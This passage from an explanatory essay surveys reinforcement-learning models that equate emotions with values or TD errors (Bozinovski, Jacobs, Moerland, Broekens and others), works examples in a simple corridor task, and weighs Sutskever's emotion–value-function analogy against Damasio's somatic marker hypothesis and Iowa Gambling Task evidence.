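Suppose an agent in the corridor has an inborn emotion of 1 towards the exit and none towards A, B or C. On the first trip, the number for leaving C rises to 1. On the second trip, C now evokes a positive emotion, so the number for moving from B to C rises to 1. On the third trip, the number for moving from A to B rises to 1 for the same reason. The emotion spreads back by one state per trip, as the TD error did.

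Moerland and colleagues, who surveyed 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning, describe Bozinovski's emotion as the expected cumulative reward of an action. They credit him with a precursor of Q-learning, published in 1982, seven years before Watkins introduced Q-learning. In the title of a 1999 paper, Bozinovski calls the Crossbar Adaptive Array the first connectionist network (one made of simple neuron-like units) to solve the problem of delayed reinforcement. Unlike Q-learning, the rule above doesn't subtract the old estimate, so the numbers keep growing with practice instead of settling at an expected return.

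### Where the emotions come from

Later researchers have derived emotions from many other parts of an agent. The survey sorts their models by source:

| Source of the emotion | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Fear of a state is the lowest action value the agent has ever had there |
| TD error | A positive error is happiness and a negative one is unhappiness |
| Average reward | Valence compares recent rewards with the long-term average |
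| Reward | The reward itself is the emotional signal |
| Bodily needs | Low energy produces sadness |
| Appraisals | The agent evaluates how new or how relevant a situation is |
| Direct wiring | A signal from the collision detector produces frustration |

In 1998, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam described a robot that was one of the earliest models of emotion based on bodily needs. Its internal variables included hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature. Pain rose when the robot hit something, and restlessness rose when it made no progress. Collisions caused fear, restlessness caused anger and low energy caused sadness. Hunger or restlessness made the robot less sensitive to fear.

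Appraisals are harder to turn into mathematics. Pedro Sequeira and colleagues defined the relevance of a state as 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. In the corridor, the exit is three moves from A, two from B and one from C, so relevance is 0.25 at A, 0.33 at B and 0.5 at C. Other appraisals have no agreed formula. Sequeira's group measured an agent's control over a situation by how often the agent had visited the state. Other researchers used the agent's ratio of successes to failures, or the absence of obstacles.

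Researchers also disagree about what produces a given emotion. In different models, anger comes from a lack of progress, from shrinking rewards, from a combination of hunger, homesickness and high energy, or from cooperating with others who then defect. All of these can make a person angry, but they are computed differently, so two programs that model anger may have little in common.

### What the emotions do

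An emotion can change an agent's reward, its state, the settings of its learning algorithm or its choice of action. Many agents receive extra reward for positive emotions or for meeting a bodily need, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. In others, the emotion is part of the state. When the social robot Maggie becomes afraid, fear replaces its strongest need in its state, so the robot learns separate action values for when it is afraid.

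The neuroscientist Kenji Doya inspired the models that change learning settings. He proposed that four chemicals in the brain correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning. In 2012 two teams, led by Shi and by Von Haugwitz, linked emotions to the same quantities:

| Quantity | Doya's chemical | Shi's emotion | Von Haugwitz's emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | Dopamine | Joy | Joy |
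| Discount factor | Serotonin | Relief | Fear |
| Randomness of choices | Noradrenaline | Anger | Anger |
| Learning rate | Acetylcholine | Fear | Surprise |

Von Haugwitz's team set the discount factor, γ, to 1 minus the level of fear. If an agent in the corridor with the side door has a fear of 0.6, its γ is 0.4, low enough that it takes the door. With a fear of 0.1, it would go forward. Fear makes this agent short-sighted, whereas in Shi's scheme it changes how fast the agent learns.

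The randomness setting is called the temperature. An agent with action values of 9 and 5 picks the better action about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 73% of the time at a temperature of 4. Joost Broekens, who co-wrote the survey, used valence to adjust the temperature, so that the agent's exploration depended on how well things had been going.

Many of these studies report that agents with emotions earned more reward or learned faster than agents without them. These results don't always isolate the effect of the emotions. In two of the projects, only the emotional agents could estimate their distance from the goal.

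In some models, the emotion doesn't affect the agent and can only inform an observer. The survey puts Bozinovski's network in this group, which is debatable because the number he called emotion trains the network. However, his agent would learn the same way if he had called that number something else, and this is true of several of the models that follow.

### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one of the simplest models. Hope or fear is the value of the current state:

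HF(Sₜ) = V(Sₜ)

A positive value is hope and a negative value is fear. Joy or distress depends on the latest step:

J = [Rₜ₊₁ + V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)] × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the action would lead to the state the agent reached. The expression in square brackets is the TD error without the discount factor, and the last factor makes joy or distress stronger when the step was improbable. The model developed from a master's thesis by Jacobs (2013), *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*, which also covered emotions about whether an expectation is confirmed.

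In the original corridor, every move is certain, so 1 − P is 0 and the agent's modelled joy is always 0, even when it first receives 10. An agent could avoid this by using its own estimate of P, learned from experience.

Suppose instead that leaving C leads to a paying exit (reward 10) with probability 0.8 and to an empty exit (reward 0) with probability 0.2. With γ at 0.9, C is worth 8, B is worth 7.2 and A is worth 6.48. An agent that has learned these values has more hope at each step towards the exit. Its joy and distress are:

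| Step | Reward plus change in value | 1 − P | Joy or distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 7.2 − 6.48 = 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 + 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C to paying exit | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C to empty exit | 0 + 0 − 8 = −8 | 0.8 | −6.4 |

The empty exit is four times as far from the agent's expectation as the paying exit, but it causes a reaction 16 times as strong. The first two rows also show a problem with leaving out the discount factor: the expression in brackets stays above 0 even though the agent has nothing left to learn about these steps. The agent avoids permanent joy only because the moves are certain.

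Jacobs and colleagues tested the model by comparing its behaviour with findings from psychology. Their agent collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, which roughly matches child development, as infants show distress and pleasure in their first months and fear at about seven or eight months. Joy faded when the agent received the same reward repeatedly (habituation), and fear faded when the expected harm stopped coming (extinction). More randomness in the task made joy and distress stronger. The researchers could not confirm that lower expectations reduce hope and make the later joy or distress more intense. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015) presents a longer account of the same idea.

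Most of the successes follow from the way TD learning works. When all estimates start at 0, hope and fear are 0 everywhere until an error changes an estimate, so joy or distress has to come before hope or fear. Errors also shrink as predictions improve, so habituation is expected. These results show that the labels are not obviously wrong, but it would be hard to build a model from TD errors that didn't produce them.

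### Turning hope into fear

Changing the zero point of reward is a harder test for this model. In the earlier example of a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward turned a value of 9 into −1. According to the model, the agent has gone from strong hope to mild fear, although its behaviour and its prospects relative to any alternative are unchanged.

Joy also changes, because its formula has no discount factor. The formula's two values fall by the same amount and cancel out, so the lower reward reduces every reaction by 1 × (1 − P). If the discount factor is restored, the change disappears once the agent has adjusted its estimates.

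A supporter of the model could reply that 0 is meaningful for an animal, perhaps as the point at which its needs are met. Another solution is to define hope and fear by errors instead of values.

### Hope and fear as anticipated errors

In 2016, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker took this second approach in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that a value averages over good and bad futures, whereas people hope for or fear particular events. They started from Reisenzein's theory, in which the strength of an emotion is the product of a belief (how probable an event is) and a desire (how good or bad it would be). In their model, joy is the positive TD error of the step just taken, because it concerns something certain. Hope and fear concern uncertain events, so the agent has to look ahead to estimate them.

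The agent uses a learned model of its environment to simulate possible paths. For a path of d steps from the present state s₀ to a future state s′, it calculates

probability of the path × [discounted rewards on the way + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀)]

If several paths lead to the same state, their results are added together. Hope is the highest total for any future state, if that total is above 0, and fear is the lowest, if it is below 0.

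In the corridor with two possible exits, an agent in C has a hope of 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 1.6 and a fear of 0.2 × (0 − 8) = −1.6. If leaving C always gave a reward of 8, the state would still be worth 8, but hope and fear would both be 0. Jacobs and colleagues' model gives a hope of 8 in both cases. Subtracting 1 from every reward in a never-ending task doesn't change hope or fear under the first calculation, because the changes to the reward and to the values of the current and next states cancel out.

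Moerland and colleagues tested the method in three small simulated tasks. In one, a taxi had to deliver a passenger, but 30% of attempted drop-offs failed. The agent first succeeded after about 400 steps. It still registered no hope on its next approaches to the destination, because it had never seen a drop-off fail and so treated success as certain. After the first failure, at about step 500, it registered hope on each approach.

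In the second task, the agent walked near a cliff and sometimes slipped when it was beside the edge. An agent that simulated 100 paths of four steps detected the danger from four squares away. With only 15 paths, or paths of two steps, it sometimes missed the danger. The agent's fear also depended on how it chose its actions. An agent that occasionally moved at random was especially afraid beside the cliff, because it might walk over the edge. One that favoured actions with higher values had little fear of walking over the edge but was more afraid further away, because it might step onto the slippery path.

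The third task was a version of Pac-Man, in which the agent had to reach a pellet in the middle of a maze and avoid a ghost. Hope was highest just before corners, where the agent could not yet tell whether the ghost was waiting. It was lower beside the pellet because success was almost certain by then.

Moerland and colleagues found these patterns plausible, but they had to choose the rewards carefully. When the penalty for falling off the cliff was too small relative to the penalty for an ordinary step, an agent far from the edge feared a step back more than the cliff, because the step back was a small setback but a likely one. They considered even a penalty for falling 1,000 times as large as the one for a step debatable.

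### All emotions as TD errors

In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) extended this approach by proposing that every emotion is a manifestation of the assessment of TD errors. In his theory, joy and distress are errors about what has just happened, and hope and fear are errors about what might happen. Relief and disappointment correct an earlier fear or hope.

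Broekens illustrates the theory with a photograph of his six-year-old son looking into a ravine while the boy's mother holds on to him. The boy isn't afraid, because he doesn't imagine falling. His mother imagines him falling, and the imagined loss produces a large negative error even though she knows it isn't happening. On this account, people who worry about possible misfortunes feel real distress for the same reason.

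His argument rests on three similarities. Emotions and TD errors both arise from judging whether an event made things better or worse, both change later behaviour, and both help the individual do well in the long run. He also points out that research has linked the same brain areas to emotion and to reward learning.

The similarities make the theory worth testing, but two things can share a cause, an effect and a purpose without being the same. The theory's scope also depends on how Broekens defines emotion. For him, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to an event. It gives feedback and changes future behaviour, and it has some basis in bodily sensations. This definition excludes surprise, which need not be good or bad, as well as rage, startle, moods and disgust at a taste. Many psychologists count surprise and disgust among the basic emotions. Broekens's claim about "all emotions"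 therefore covers fewer states than it seems to, and the definition rules out some likely counterexamples.

Broekens also says that a person feels no fear of a future event that their expectations already fully include, because imagining it produces no error. This seems wrong, because it implies that someone certain of a painful operation tomorrow would feel no fear tonight. He could answer that patients are rarely sure how bad an operation will be, which leaves room for anticipated errors.

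Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, are more cautious about the labels. They write that joy, distress, hope and fear refer to particular kinds of TD error and "should not be taken literally". They want robots to express these signals so that people can follow what the robots are learning. In their hypothetical example, a new household robot wanders around a bedroom, and its owner thinks it is lost. If the robot looked happy whenever it learned something new, the owner might leave it to explore. Broekens and Chetouani doubt that the labels always suggest the right expression, since a robot that keeps getting negative errors might communicate better by looking frustrated than distressed.

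### Regret at a fork

Regret is a useful test for the theory because it concerns a choice, which may lie several steps before the bad news. Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, define regret about an action as

Regret(aₜ) = max_b Q_new(sₜ, b) − Q_new(sₜ, aₜ)

Q_new is the agent's action value after accounting for the bad news, and b ranges over all the actions it could have chosen. If the chosen action is still the best, regret is 0.

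In the corridor with the side door, the agent goes forward from B and finds that the reward for leaving C is 4 instead of 10. After a full re-evaluation, going forward from B is worth 3.6 and the door is worth 5, so the agent's regret is 1.4. If the reward had dropped only to 9, going forward would be worth 8.1. The agent would have a negative TD error but no regret, because it had still made the better choice. An earlier model treated any shortfall as regret, so it could not separate regret from disappointment.

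Broekens and Dai tested the definition in a maze that forked left to a reward of 20 and right to a reward of 30. Their agent learned to go right. They then changed the larger reward to 29, 10 or −30, let the agent walk to it once more, and compared three ways of revising the values of the actions along its path.

With a reward of 29, no method produced regret, since going right was still best. The other changes gave different results:

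| Method of revising values | Where the agent regretted its actions |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, backwards along the path | Only at the last action |
| SARSA, backwards along the path | At every action, most strongly near the end |
| Monte Carlo re-evaluation | Mainly at the fork |

SARSA and Q-learning failed because they updated only the values of actions the agent had taken. The other actions kept values from when the right branch gave a reward of 30. With SARSA, the drop in reward lowered the value of every action along the path, so each looked worse than alternatives with outdated values. The agent could therefore show regret over its first step, even though both rewards required it.

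Q-learning has the opposite problem. Once the last action has lost value, another action with an outdated estimate becomes the highest-valued one in that state. Q-learning uses this highest value to update the previous step, so the loss barely affects the values of earlier actions.

In the Monte Carlo method, the agent went back to each state on its path, tried every action there in simulation and averaged the returns. This also updated the values of the actions it had not taken. At the fork, going left was now better. Before the fork, the agent could still put right anything it had lost. When the reward fell to −30, there was also some regret in the right branch, because turning back would still have been better than carrying on.

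Broekens and Dai conclude that regret needs a TD error and some ability to imagine alternatives. The same bad outcome produced regret in three different places, depending on what else the agent computed. Their conclusion fits the evidence that children begin to feel regret at about seven, later than joy or sadness. However, Broekens and Dai relied on their own judgment that the fork in the maze was the sensible place for regret, and did not compare the agent's regret with ratings from people in the same maze.

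### A signal for "aha!"

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, started from a practical problem rather than an emotion. People who teach robots often think that a robot isn't learning when it is. Among 816 observers' statements about learning agents, the researchers found remarks such as "It didn't learn anything". An agent's value estimates may improve long before its behaviour does.

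Their signal, Insight, is the average size of the agent's recent TD errors, whether positive or negative:

Insightₜ = (1/N) × (|δₜ₋₁| + |δₜ₋₂| + … + |δₜ₋ₙ|)

In the experiment N was 5, so the signal covered the last five steps. In the first two trips down the original corridor, the last five errors were 0, 10, 0, 4.5 and 5, which gives an Insight of 3.9. The signal has no sign, so it can't distinguish joy from distress. It is closer to what psychologists call arousal than to valence, although Hilpert and colleagues compare it with the "aha!" moment of suddenly seeing a solution.

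They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 squares. The robot received a reward of 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt, 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for breaking a vase. They ran 300 episodes with each of five random seeds.

At first, Insight peaked just after rewards and penalties. The peak then moved back towards the start of the route as the robot learned what its earlier steps led to. High peaks came within the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rate of reward visibly improved. Insight continued in weaker waves after the robot's behaviour had settled, because the values were still changing.

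Vases produced the highest average Insight. The robot soon learned to avoid them, so it rarely corrected its estimates there, and each new accident differed greatly from what it had estimated. Hilpert and colleagues compare this with trauma but say the word should not be taken literally. They also do not equate the TD error with affect or human insight.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it cannot show whether the signal helps anyone teach a robot. Insight could also mislead a teacher when outcomes depend on chance. An agent that has perfectly learned the corridor with two exits still has an error of 2 or −8 whenever it leaves C, so its Insight would never fade even though it has nothing more to learn.

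### What would validate the labels?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a signal deserves an emotion's name to the extent that it behaves like that emotion in people and animals. This standard is reasonable, but the behaviour must also distinguish the emotion from other signals. Joy fades with repetition, but so does an agent's interest in new states, so habituation alone cannot show that a signal is joy.

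In their survey, Moerland and colleagues also found weaknesses in how researchers test and describe their models. Most teams built their own task, and Moerland and colleagues found no case in which others had reused one. Many papers did not fully explain how an agent's needs or appraisals produced its emotions, which makes the studies hard to replicate. They recommend comparing emotional agents with ordinary ones if the aim is faster learning, and with psychological theories or, ideally, human data if the aim is realism.

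Researchers can also make it harder to choose a label that suits them by naming parts of a model only after training. Williams and colleagues (2015) did this with two units that they trained to adjust the settings of a robot's navigation system. One unit responded to progress and control and made the robot speed up. The other responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down. They called the first "happy" and the second "fear", though these names were still their own interpretation.

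An emotion label can be useful to people even if it is psychologically wrong. In one study, people who talked with an emotional robot reported more effective communication. Participants in another felt more connected to the robot and thought it more intelligent. These findings are good reasons to give a robot expressions, but they don't show that the robot's signal works like a human emotion. A robot that seems more intelligent than it is may also mislead its users.

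The best evidence would come from situations in which two models make different predictions. Suppose one group knows that they will lose £5, and another group faces a coin toss between losing £10 and losing nothing. Both situations have a value of −5. If fear is a negative value, both groups should be equally afraid. If fear is an anticipated TD error, the first group should feel none, while each person in the second should have a fear of 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −2.5 and an equally strong hope. Experimenters could ask both groups to rate hope and fear separately while they wait, as earlier studies did with happiness.

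## Are emotions the human value function?

Sutskever's comparison rests largely on a story about a man who lost his emotions and then could hardly make a decision. Studies of similar patients suggest that emotion helps people choose well, although their brain damage may affect more than emotion. The studies don't show that emotion helps by estimating future reward, as a value function does. Emotions might instead adjust a value function or supply the reward it predicts. Different remarks by Sutskever fit each of these readings.

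### What Sutskever said

The subject came up when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what in human life corresponds to pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Sutskever thought evolution might give people something that pretraining does not, and gave the patient's story as an example. Patel was the first to suggest that the missing thing was "value function-like", something that tells a person what the end reward of a decision should be. He then asked what the machine-learning analogue of emotion was, and Sutskever replied that it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

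Sutskever immediately qualified the comparison between emotions and value functions. He said machine learning has no great analogue for emotion, because value functions don't play a prominent role in what people do now (developers who train critics usually discard them). But that reason is about current practice, and a value function could be a good analogue of emotion even if nobody used one.

A few minutes later he made a different claim, that the patient's case might suggest that the human value function "is modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". This would make emotions separate from the value function they act on.

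Sutskever also explained why value functions are useful. A chess player who loses a piece knows she made a mistake without playing to the end. Similarly, a model that decides after a thousand steps that an approach is unpromising could immediately learn not to start on it. Sutskever called this a reward signal, but in the terms used here the reward is still 0, and the model learns from a drop in the value estimate, which gives a negative TD error.

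Later in the interview he played down the importance of value functions. He said that anything you can do with one, you can do without it, "just more slowly", and he considered it a more fundamental problem that models generalise much worse than people. Losing a way of saving time could still explain the patient's bad decisions, even though it seems he should have reached good ones eventually. A program can attempt a task thousands of times, but a person choosing a business partner gets very few attempts and will choose badly if he learns too slowly.

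### Who was the patient?

Sutskever remembered reading about a man, whom he did not name, whose brain damage, from "a stroke or an accident", had left him without sadness, anger or any other emotion. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

The description resembles Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, but the match is an inference. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) summarise his case in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. Because of a brain tumour, he lost tissue on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, and in related areas. Afterwards he could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. His working memory, attention, mental flexibility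 and social knowledge were unimpaired, and he did better than normal on many laboratory tests.

Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, better fits Sutskever's mention of an accident. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his frontal lobes, and afterward he made risky financial decisions and could not keep a job. But Sutskever's patient did well on modern tests of reasoning, which did not exist in Gage's lifetime.

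*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary, questions whether the man had really lost all emotion. Its author finds it hard to see how someone with no emotion could function at all. If the man was Elliot, this doubt is justified. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes such patients' ability to express emotion and experience feelings only as compromised. When his group showed patients pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes, their skin did not become slightly better at conducting electricity, the usual sign of arousal, but it responded normally to loud noises.

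Another possibility raised in the commentary is that the damage may have affected thinking as well as emotion. Elliot's normal test results are evidence against a general loss of reasoning, but they don't rule out a narrower one.

### How a bodily reaction could guide a choice

Damasio explains these patients' decisions with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When a charming stranger later proposes a deal, she recalls facts about such deals, and the link also brings back something like the sick feeling, which marks the deal as bad.

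The marker can arise in two ways. In what Damasio calls the body loop, her stomach tightens and her brain registers the change. In the "as if" loop, her brain produces the activity that a tight stomach would cause, without involving the body. She may notice the result as a feeling, or it may bias her choice without her knowledge.

Damasio thinks markers make reasoning manageable by quickly removing some options and favouring others. Suppose a person planning a day has ten options at each of four points, which gives 10,000 possible plans. If markers rule out eight of the ten options each time, only 16 plans remain. Without markers, all the options seem about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic alone. Damasio says this is slow and may ignore past experience. He also mentions a related pattern of random and impulsive choices.

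A value function could save even more work, because an agent with accurate action values would compare ten numbers at each point instead of thinking through plans. Damasio also described the markers as a kind of prediction. He wrote that the brains of healthy people playing a card game "were gradually learning to predict a bad outcome" (quoted in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*).

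An agent can also narrow a search without estimating values. AlphaGo Zero's network produced move probabilities as well as a value, and a program can use such probabilities to decide which moves to examine. A somatic marker might similarly be a learned habit of ignoring certain options, which would make it more like part of a policy than a value function.

A person choosing socks has only a few options, all about equally good, so an agent with accurate value estimates could take any pair. Someone who spends hours choosing seems to lack the sense that further thought isn't worth the time. One could treat this sense as an estimate of the value of continuing to think, but the algorithms described so far don't account for the time spent thinking.

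### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a laboratory test that their patients would fail, because the patients did well on the existing ones. In the Iowa Gambling Task, which Bechara and colleagues published in 1994, a player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks cards from four decks. The player doesn't know that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

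| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Losses | Five, from $150 to $350 | One of $1,250 | Five of $50 | One of $250 |
| Total for ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more at first but lose $25 per card on average. Decks C and D gain $25 per card.

The first study compared six patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, settling on them by about halfway through. The patients kept choosing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Elliot played several times and never improved.

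The researchers then measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to show a response in the four seconds or so before they took a card from a bad deck, and the response grew as the game went on. The patients showed no such response before choosing, although they responded normally when they lost money.

In a third study, the researchers stopped players every ten cards and asked what they knew about the game. Healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to show the skin response, before they could say which decks were good. About 30% of the healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally, while half of the patients worked it out and still played badly. The study had ten healthy players and six patients, so these last two findings each come from about three people.

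An agent with value estimates could learn the game without anything like a bodily reaction. Suppose its estimates start at $0 and it moves them a tenth of the way towards each result. After eight wins from deck B, it values the deck at about $57 a card. The ninth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, which lowers the estimate to about −$64. After ten cards from deck D, it values that deck at about $8 a card, so it should now prefer D. The healthy players' choices therefore fit a value function, but they don't show that emotion provides it.

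### Do people need emotion to play well?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that healthy players know much more about the decks than the Iowa group had thought. The Iowa group had asked vague questions, such as how players felt about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 people to rate each deck and say how much they expected it to win or lose over ten cards. Players who chose well could nearly always describe the decks reasonably accurately. Players also identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. A player who can say how much a deck will win or lose over ten cards has in effect reported a value estimate, and might have reached it by ordinary reasoning. The skin response could then be a result of that knowledge.

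Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis is about emotion, whether or not the emotional signals are conscious. They also pointed out that knowing which decks are good doesn't ensure good choices, so something else must connect knowledge with action. Maia and McClelland answered that a player who knows a deck seems bad may still try it to learn more. This explanation is reasonable for healthy players early in the game, but less convincing for patients who keep choosing the bad decks until they have lost everything.

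Dunn and colleagues think the Iowa group's reply puts less emphasis on unconscious signals than its earlier work did, and makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other theories of decision-making. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders of the hypothesis consider none of the criticisms fatal and cite other kinds of data to support it. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes the hypothesis as the claim that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. Players' knowledge of the decks would therefore not refute the hypothesis, but whether the emotion comes first is disputed.

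Maia and McClelland's data also raise a problem for both sides. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that healthy players took far more cards from deck B than from deck A, although the two lose the same amount on average. Players who answered the original questions took 27 cards from B and 14.4 from A, while those who answered the new questions took 22 and 14.5. Players seemed to like deck B because it wins on nine cards out of ten, as does the profitable deck D. Chiu and colleagues conclude that people play shortsightedly, whether emotion or knowledge guides them. This seems too strong, since both groups still took most of their cards from the good decks (59 and 64 out of 100), but something other than an accurate long-run average clearly affected their choices.

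It is also unclear what the skin response measures. In the original task, the bad decks have larger wins and losses as well as worse totals. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks, but now their skin response was larger before they chose from the good decks. The response thus seemed to follow the size of the wins and losses. Damasio's group replied that markers can signal good outcomes too, or that players felt a warning about large losses and overrode it. Either reply could be right, but an agent could not pick a deck from this response alone, because it can precede a good or a bad choice. It resembles arousal, or an estimate of how widely the returns vary, more than a value.

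Some people also learn the game without the skin response. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor performers. Only the good performers had a stronger skin response before bad choices than before good ones, but the moderate performers had also learned to prefer the good decks.

Other researchers tested people who receive less feedback from their bodies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents many automatic bodily responses, played better than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck played as well as healthy people. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that these patients still had other bodily signals, such as those from the face, or used the "as if" loop. Dunn and colleagues object that it is virtually impossible to find someone with neither bodily feedback nor an "as if" loop, so this part of the theory is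 hard to disprove. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on bodily feedback.

Sutskever's analogy doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. If the brain estimates value without using signals from the body, Damasio would be wrong about the mechanism, but emotion could still work like a value function.

### What else could the damage have impaired?

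Deck B looks good at first because its first eight cards only win. To play well, a person has to abandon a choice that has been working, which psychologists call reversal learning. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are often poor at this. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes, citing Dunn and colleagues, that this difficulty could explain the patients' results on the gambling task.

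The Iowa group had tried a version in which the good decks had large immediate losses and even larger delayed wins. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that the patients still favoured the bad decks. This suggests that they were not simply attracted by large wins or indifferent to losses, but it doesn't refute the reversal explanation, since the good decks may look bad at first in this version. If reversal is the problem, patients should do much better when the order of the cards doesn't mislead them at the start.

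In reinforcement learning terms, someone who can't reverse a choice has a value estimate that doesn't change enough, or a policy that doesn't follow the estimate. But patients could also fail because their estimates change too much. Dunn and colleagues cite a study by Busemeyer and Stout, whose model suggests that patients' choices depend more on the latest result than on earlier ones. Suppose the agent in the earlier example moves its estimates nine-tenths of the way towards each result. The large loss on deck B would lower its estimate to about −$1,025 a card, but two more wins from B would bring it back to $89, so the loss would soon have little effect on the agent's choices.

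Doing well in the game also takes other abilities. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that patients with damage to the amygdala, the striatum or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (towards the upper side of the frontal lobes) have done poorly. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment where healthy people played a harder version of the game while remembering a string of digits. They made worse choices, and their skin responses before choosing also developed less well. The markers themselves may therefore require working memory.

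One patient, known as RMB, is a particular problem for Damasio's explanation. RMB had damage to the inner side of the left frontal lobe and to part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and played the game badly, but had normal feelings and bodily responses when shown emotional pictures. Frontal damage can therefore impair play without impairing these reactions. However, RMB might still have lacked the specific reactions that help people anticipate losses, and Elliot's poor decisions may have had a different cause.

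Performance on the game may not reflect everyday decisions very well either. About 20% of healthy adults choose from the bad decks more often than from the good ones, and most of them presumably manage their lives better than Elliot did.

### Helping with decisions and estimating return

Even if further studies proved that Elliot chose badly because he had lost emotional reactions, they would support only the weakest claim about emotions and value functions, that both help an agent choose well. Attention, memory and a good policy also do this. To show that emotions estimate return, researchers would have to find that emotions track total future reward.

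The gambling task can't easily show this because a choice in one round has no real effect on the options in the next. Taking a card brings a win or a loss, and then the player faces the same four decks. The "future consequences" that patients ignore are the results of drawing from the same deck again, so a player only has to remember each deck's average payoff. In the corridor, by contrast, moving from A to B brings no reward and is worthwhile only because of what comes later. The participants who told Parr and colleagues how they felt while waiting for an outcome also made choices that each brought one payoff and didn't affect their later options.

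A better experiment would separate the next reward from the return. Suppose a red card pays $1 and gives the player another card worth $10, while a blue card pays $5 and ends the game. Without discounting, red is worth $11 and blue is worth $5. Red's value falls to $1 if the experimenter announces that the game will end after this choice. If feelings estimate return, the player should feel better about red before the announcement and about blue after it, even though the immediate payments haven't changed. The experimenter could also announce a change in the second card's value, to see whether feelings about red change before the player picks it again.

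Even a perfect match would only show a correlation, because the player might work out the return by reasoning and then feel good about the answer. Researchers would also need to change the feeling without changing what the player knows, and check whether the player's choices changed by a corresponding amount.

### Three readings of the analogy

The simplest reading of the comparison is that emotions are value estimates. Dread of a meeting would then be a low estimate of how it will go, much as Bozinovski treated emotion in his 1981 network. Emotions could instead adjust value estimates, for example by changing the discount factor or the learning rate. On a third reading, emotions supply reward, so an unpleasant feeling is one of the things that value estimates predict.

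The corridor with the side door shows how these differ. Suppose the agent has learned that going forward from B is worth 9 and taking the door is worth 5, but its emotion disappears just before it chooses.

| Reading | What the emotion is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions are values | The estimates of 9 and 5 | The agent can't rank the two actions |
| Emotions adjust values | A setting, such as the discount factor | The agent still ranks them, but the order may change |
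| Emotions supply reward | The rewards of 10 and 5 | The agent goes forward as usual, until its estimates fall |

In the second case, the agent would switch to the door if losing the emotion lowered its discount factor enough and it recalculated. In the third case, the agent learns that something is wrong only after it reaches an exit and receives nothing.

The Iowa results fit the third reading, that emotions supply only reward, least well. The patients' skin responded normally when they lost money, so they apparently still reacted to outcomes. But they no longer showed the response before a choice, which is when an agent would consult its value estimates. If emotions supplied only reward, we would also expect a patient's old preferences to fade gradually after the injury, as experience corrected them, so it would help to know how quickly such patients' decisions get worse.

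Choosing between the first two readings is harder. Patients who could say which decks were bad but still took cards from them seem to have had some kind of estimate. On the first reading, they lacked a separate, emotional estimate that normally controls choice. On the second reading, they gave too little weight to the estimate they had, or too much to the next win. The second reading can fit almost any result unless its supporters specify which setting each emotion changes.

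Fear could be read as a low value or as something that lowers the discount factor, and the two readings make different predictions. If fear is a low value, a person afraid of dogs should avoid dogs and the places where dogs are likely to be. If fear lowers the discount factor, a person frightened by a dog should also become less willing to wait for a larger payment. Experimenters could test this with choices unrelated to the cause of the fear.

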